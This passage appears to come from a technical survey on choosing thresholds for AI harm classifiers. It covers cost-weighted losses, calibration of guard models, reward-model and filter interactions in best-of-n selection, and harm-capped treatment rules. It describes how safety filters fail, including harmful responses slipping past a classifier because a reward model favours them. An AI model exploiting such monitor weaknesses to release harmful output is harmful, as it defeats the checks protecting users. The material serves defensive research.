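Reviewers should therefore start with the prompts near the threshold. Even a perfect ranking of prompts by danger would not show which ones those are, and sending reviewers the most dangerous prompts first would waste most of their time on answers that the system should refuse anyway. Reviewers also tire, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that, at each of three levels of reviewer capacity, the least danger got through when the guard referred only some of the cases to people.

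### Unequal costs as weights

A direct loss for the release decision follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Refusing a safe answer loses 1. Releasing a harmful one loses 19, which is the cost of 20 less the answer's value of 1. Let $h$ be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, and let the system release when the score $s$ is positive. The regret is then a weighted count of mistakes, as it was for treatment rules, and the logistic surrogate is

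$$\ell = (1-h)\log(1+e^{-s}) + 19\,h\log(1+e^{s}).$$

For a text with harm probability $p$, the expected loss is lowest at

$$s = \log\frac{1-p}{p} - \log 19,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is below 0.05. Without the weight, the best score would be the log-odds that the text is safe, and the system would have to release only above $\log 19$, about 2.94. For a model flexible enough to fit every text, weighting the loss and moving the threshold are the same thing.

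A less flexible model can't avoid all errors, and the weights change where they occur. Near the minimum of the unweighted loss, a small error in the score raises the loss about five times as much for a text with a harm probability of 0.5 as for one at 0.05, although nobody would release the text at 0.5. With the weights, the two errors raise the loss equally. However, the weights also add noise. If 1% of responses are harmful, 1,000 labels include about ten with a weight of 19, and by the usual formula for weighted data the whole set is equivalent to only about 300 equally weighted labels.

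### When the costs or the definition of harm change

Suppose the developer later raises the penalty for harm to 50, so that release requires a harm probability below 0.02. With the logistic loss, the developer only needs to subtract $\log(49/19)$, about 0.95, from every score. With a weighted hinge loss, the developer has to train the model again, because the expected loss is lowest at +1 for every response with a harm probability below the old threshold and at −1 for every response above it. Responses with harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 therefore both score +1, and no adjustment of the scores can release the first and refuse the second, as the new rule requires.

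Generality trades off against focus in practice. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a housing subsidy that goes first to a protected group, except where it would barely raise a household's income or where that income is already likely to exceed a limit. To apply this rule, an agency must predict both the subsidy's effect and the household's income. A harm classifier that predicts probabilities could serve a medical service and a fiction website with different thresholds, while a model fitted to one decision would need refitting for the other. But the fitted model uses its limited capacity and data on the one boundary that matters to its owner.

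Moving a threshold handles a change in costs but not a change in what counts as harm. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested this with 4,000 prompts and responses that human annotators had sorted into five levels of severity. A strict platform would block everything above the lowest level, and a loose one only the top two levels. Even with a threshold tuned for each setting, the F1 score of Qwen3Guard, a widely used open classifier, fell by 19.2% on prompts between the strict setting and the loose one. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that get flagged.)

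Part of that fall occurs because half of the texts are unsafe under the strict definition but only a quarter are under the loose one. A classifier that caught 85% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones under both definitions would see its F1 drop from 0.85 to 0.74. The rest of the fall probably comes from the yes-or-no labels used in training. A score of 0.95 can mean that a text almost certainly breaks the rules in a minor way, and a score of 0.5 that it may break them very badly, so raising the threshold can let through the worse text.

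To fix this, Ding and colleagues trained a model to predict severity on a scale from 0 to 100. The training scores came from a language model with a detailed rubric and were adjusted to agree with the original safe and unsafe labels. A platform then sets its threshold at 20, 40 or 60, or tunes it on a small labelled sample. In their tests, this model was more accurate on average and lost less accuracy when the definition of harm changed. It is a more general outcome model, but training it required more detailed labels than just safe or unsafe.

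### How well calibrated harm classifiers are

A threshold of 0.05 works only if texts with a predicted probability of 0.05 turn out harmful about 5% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by the classifier's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured it for nine open classifiers on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and most classifiers were overconfident. The error also depended on which language model had written the responses. Llama-Guard's ranged from 10.5% on text from Llama 2 to 49.4% on text from Solar, so a threshold that worked for one generator can stop working when the generator is replaced.

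Newer classifiers have improved on this, though unevenly. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", instead of predicting the label from the text. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. The results also show that a model can rank prompts better but make worse decisions at a fixed threshold. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model ranked unsafe prompts better than the new classifier, scoring 89.8 against 84.5 on a measure that covers all thresholds. But at a threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was 68.9, compared with 77.6 for the new classifier.

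Unfamiliar formats remain a problem. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested public classifiers on records of AI agents using tools and on policies written by the customer. Each classifier had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of these formats. The team then rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a response, a conversation and two kinds of agent record, and trained a small classifier on all the versions. This cut its average error on the unfamiliar formats by 35 points but barely changed its error on ordinary prompts and responses.

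Having a classifier write out its reasoning before the verdict can make its scores much less useful. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning classifier's scores were at zero or one. With a threshold that flagged at most 1% of harmless content, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it caught). Such scores would also leave many ties within a pool. A classifier that gave only the label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%.

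Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every prediction by the same number, fitted on labelled data. It never changes the order of two responses, or a decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change decisions at a threshold of 0.05. If the fitted number is 2, a predicted harm probability of 0.01 becomes 0.09, and the system withholds an answer it would have released.

Average calibration error is a poor guide to how a classifier will perform at a threshold this low. A classifier could give every response a harm probability of 0.01 when the true probability is always 0.06. Its calibration error would be only 5 points, better than most of the results above, but it would release every response when it should refuse them all. A developer should check the harm rate among responses near the threshold, using responses that the system selected from pools of the size it will use, because of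 the winner's curse.

### Thresholds that do not rely on calibrated scores

Another way is to set the threshold from labelled outcomes, without assuming the scores are calibrated. *LEC* (2025) picks the threshold that accepts the most outputs while keeping the expected error rate among them below a set level. A level of 5% requires 19 safe releases for each harmful one, the same ratio as in the weighted loss.

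*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar method to the choice between a complex model and a simpler one. Its guarantee holds for any score, calibrated or not. Recalibration reduced calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of accepted cases by at most 2.5 percentage points. The number of cases the method could accept depended mainly on how well the score ranked them, although better calibration made the threshold more stable in small samples.

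The ranking has to hold across prompts, however, and training a scorer only to choose within a pool doesn't ensure that it will. If the risky and mild pools are equally common and their best candidates have the same score, 15.5% of releases are harmful at any threshold that lets those candidates through, so the system can stay below 5% only by refusing every request.

A limit on the average risk of harm is also weaker than a limit on the risk from each response. If 90% of prompts are like the mild pool and 10% are like the risky one, releasing the best candidate every time causes harm on 3.9% of prompts. The system would therefore meet a 5% limit on the average while still answering prompts on which it does far more harm than good.

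### Filtering the pool before choosing from it

A system meant to give useful and safe answers often uses a harm classifier and a reward model. It removes the candidates that the classifier rejects, returns the one with the highest reward among the rest, and refuses if none are left. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that the two models' errors can combine to let harmful responses through. If 1% of all responses are harmful, pass the classifier and have higher rewards than any safe response, the system returns one of them from 63% of pools of 100, as with the scorer that made rare large errors. The classifier's average error doesn't measure this risk, because the reward model determines which of the classifier's mistakes reach the user.

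Wachi and colleagues tested the method on 714 prompts that ask for harmful content, with up to 256 responses to each from a small language model. They counted a release as harmful if a separate classifier, HarmBench, labelled it unsafe. With a single candidate, 9.1% of the released responses were harmful. With 256 candidates, the figure rose to 13.4% using one reward model, Beaver, but fell to 6.8% using another, Skywork. The candidates and the filter were identical, so the difference came entirely from how the reward models ranked the responses that had passed. Cases in which no safe response passed the filter accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of either figure.

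Wachi and colleagues also analyse a method that limits how strongly the reward can favour any one response that passed the filter. This bounds the damage for every pool size, but it can't remove harmful responses that the filter let through. With Skywork, whose ranking was already helping, the limited method released harmful responses more often than the ordinary one (8.7% against 6.8%).

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, replace the filter with a penalty. Their system returns the candidate with the highest $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward, $c$ is a harm model's score, and $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the expected harm score, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the lowest $\lambda$ that keeps the average harm score under a chosen cap. Changing the cap requires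 a new search but no new training, because separate models predict reward and harm. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the chosen $\lambda$ may be wrong if the prompts in use differ from those in the search.

In Chittepu and colleagues' best-of-n tests, harm penalties below the one they had found broke the cap, and higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. But they trained the harm model with the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and these constants affect the average that the cap limits. The cap therefore controls the model's harm score, which may not correspond to any particular rate of actual harm. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, its ratings hardly changed with the penalty. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one overall assessment of quality.

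### Combined losses and "refuse" as an option

A developer can also build both needs into one model. One possible loss adds a selection term to the ordinary loss for a classifier:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy on harm labels} + \mu \times \text{softmax-weighted regret within the pool}.$$

The cross-entropy ties each score to an observed frequency, and the selection term adds weight to ordering the candidates that compete with each other. The two terms conflict once the order is right. For two responses with harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, softmax-weighted regret keeps falling as the gap between the predictions widens, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the predictions are exactly 0.01 and 0.02. A large $\mu$ therefore damages calibration, and the developer should recalibrate after training. In the HelpSteer experiments, a term for the level of the scores helped with choices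 across prompts, which is some reason to keep one.

Pham and colleagues combine a classification loss with a miscalibration penalty that is larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence. The penalty applies equally to a classifier that is too sure a text is harmful and to one that is too sure it is safe, so the developer still has to set the threshold to reflect how bad releasing a harmful text is compared with withholding a safe one.

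Another design makes refusal one of the candidates. In the pools above, refusing has a quality of 0, while the two responses have qualities of −5 and −7 in the risky pool and 0.8 and 0.6 in the mild one. If the score of refusing is fixed at 0, adding a constant to the responses' scores can change the choice, so a model trained with a loss such as softmax-weighted regret has to learn the level of those scores as well as their order.

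Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect preference labels in this way. The annotator picks the best response or rejects them all, and the probability of picking response $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

where the 1 stands for rejection. The score $r_i$ is then the log-odds of picking that response over rejecting everything, and zero marks the point where the two are equally likely. That point reflects the annotators' own standards. If they reject an answer only when harm seems more likely than not, a developer who wants to refuse at 5% needs a much higher threshold.

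Rho and Lee also warn against resampling the data to make rejections as common as acceptances. If annotators reject 10% of the time and the developer resamples the data to raise that rate to 50%, every score falls by $\log 9$, about 2.2. The weight of 19 produced the same kind of shift on purpose, but here it would make the system refuse too often.

Rho and Lee tested the model on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of the annotators. When the system returned the highest-scoring candidate, the number of unacceptable responses that the model scored above zero rose from 104 in 1,000 prompts with one candidate to 210 with 32. They then raised the threshold with the number of candidates, from 0.26 for four to 0.75 for 32, to allow for the winner's curse. With two rounds of 16 candidates, the count fell to 63, while average quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. The simulated annotators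 matched the model's assumptions exactly, so real ones would probably produce a smaller improvement.

### Treatment rules with a capped harm rate

In medicine, harm often means that a patient does worse with a treatment than without it. The usual treatment rule, which maximises the average outcome, can harm many people in this sense. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, compare two groups of patients. A drug helps 80% of one group and harms the remaining 20%. In the other group, it helps 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both groups, so the usual rule treats everyone.

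Wu and colleagues instead maximise the average outcome subject to a cap on the share of people harmed. When the cap matters, they prove that the best rule treats a patient only if

$$\text{benefit rate} > (1 + \beta)\times\text{harm rate},$$

where a stricter cap means a larger $\beta$. The group with no harm always gets the drug, and the group with 20% harm gets it only if $\beta$ is below 3. If the groups are equally large, treating everyone harms 10% of patients. A cap of 5% then rules out treating the whole of the group at risk, and leaving that group untreated gives up half of the total benefit. As with the price of harm in best-of-n, a new cap changes only $\beta$, so a plug-in rule can reuse its estimates of benefit and harm.

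The harm rate is hard to estimate because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the drug. Suppose that in the group where the drug harms nobody, 20% would recover without it. A trial would then show 80% recovering with the drug and 20% without it in both groups, so nobody could distinguish the groups from the trial data. Wu and colleagues propose planning for the highest harm rate consistent with the data, which here is 20%, or for a less extreme value of that bound. They also let experts limit the correlation between a patient's two outcomes. If patients who would recover without the drug are at least as likely as others to recover with it, the harm rate here can't exceed 4%.

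Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a series of decisions. They subtract $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate, measured against a reference action, from each recorded outcome and then train a policy on the adjusted outcomes. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery only at the first stage gives 29 and does worse in a quarter of them. Averaged over patients and stages, surgery only at the first stage is better for any $\beta$ above 0.5. Because $\beta$ is applied before training, changing it requires retraining the policy.

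The same cap could apply to a system that replaces its usual response with one a scorer chose. The new responses might be better on average but worse for a fifth of users. A developer could estimate that share by asking users to compare the two responses.
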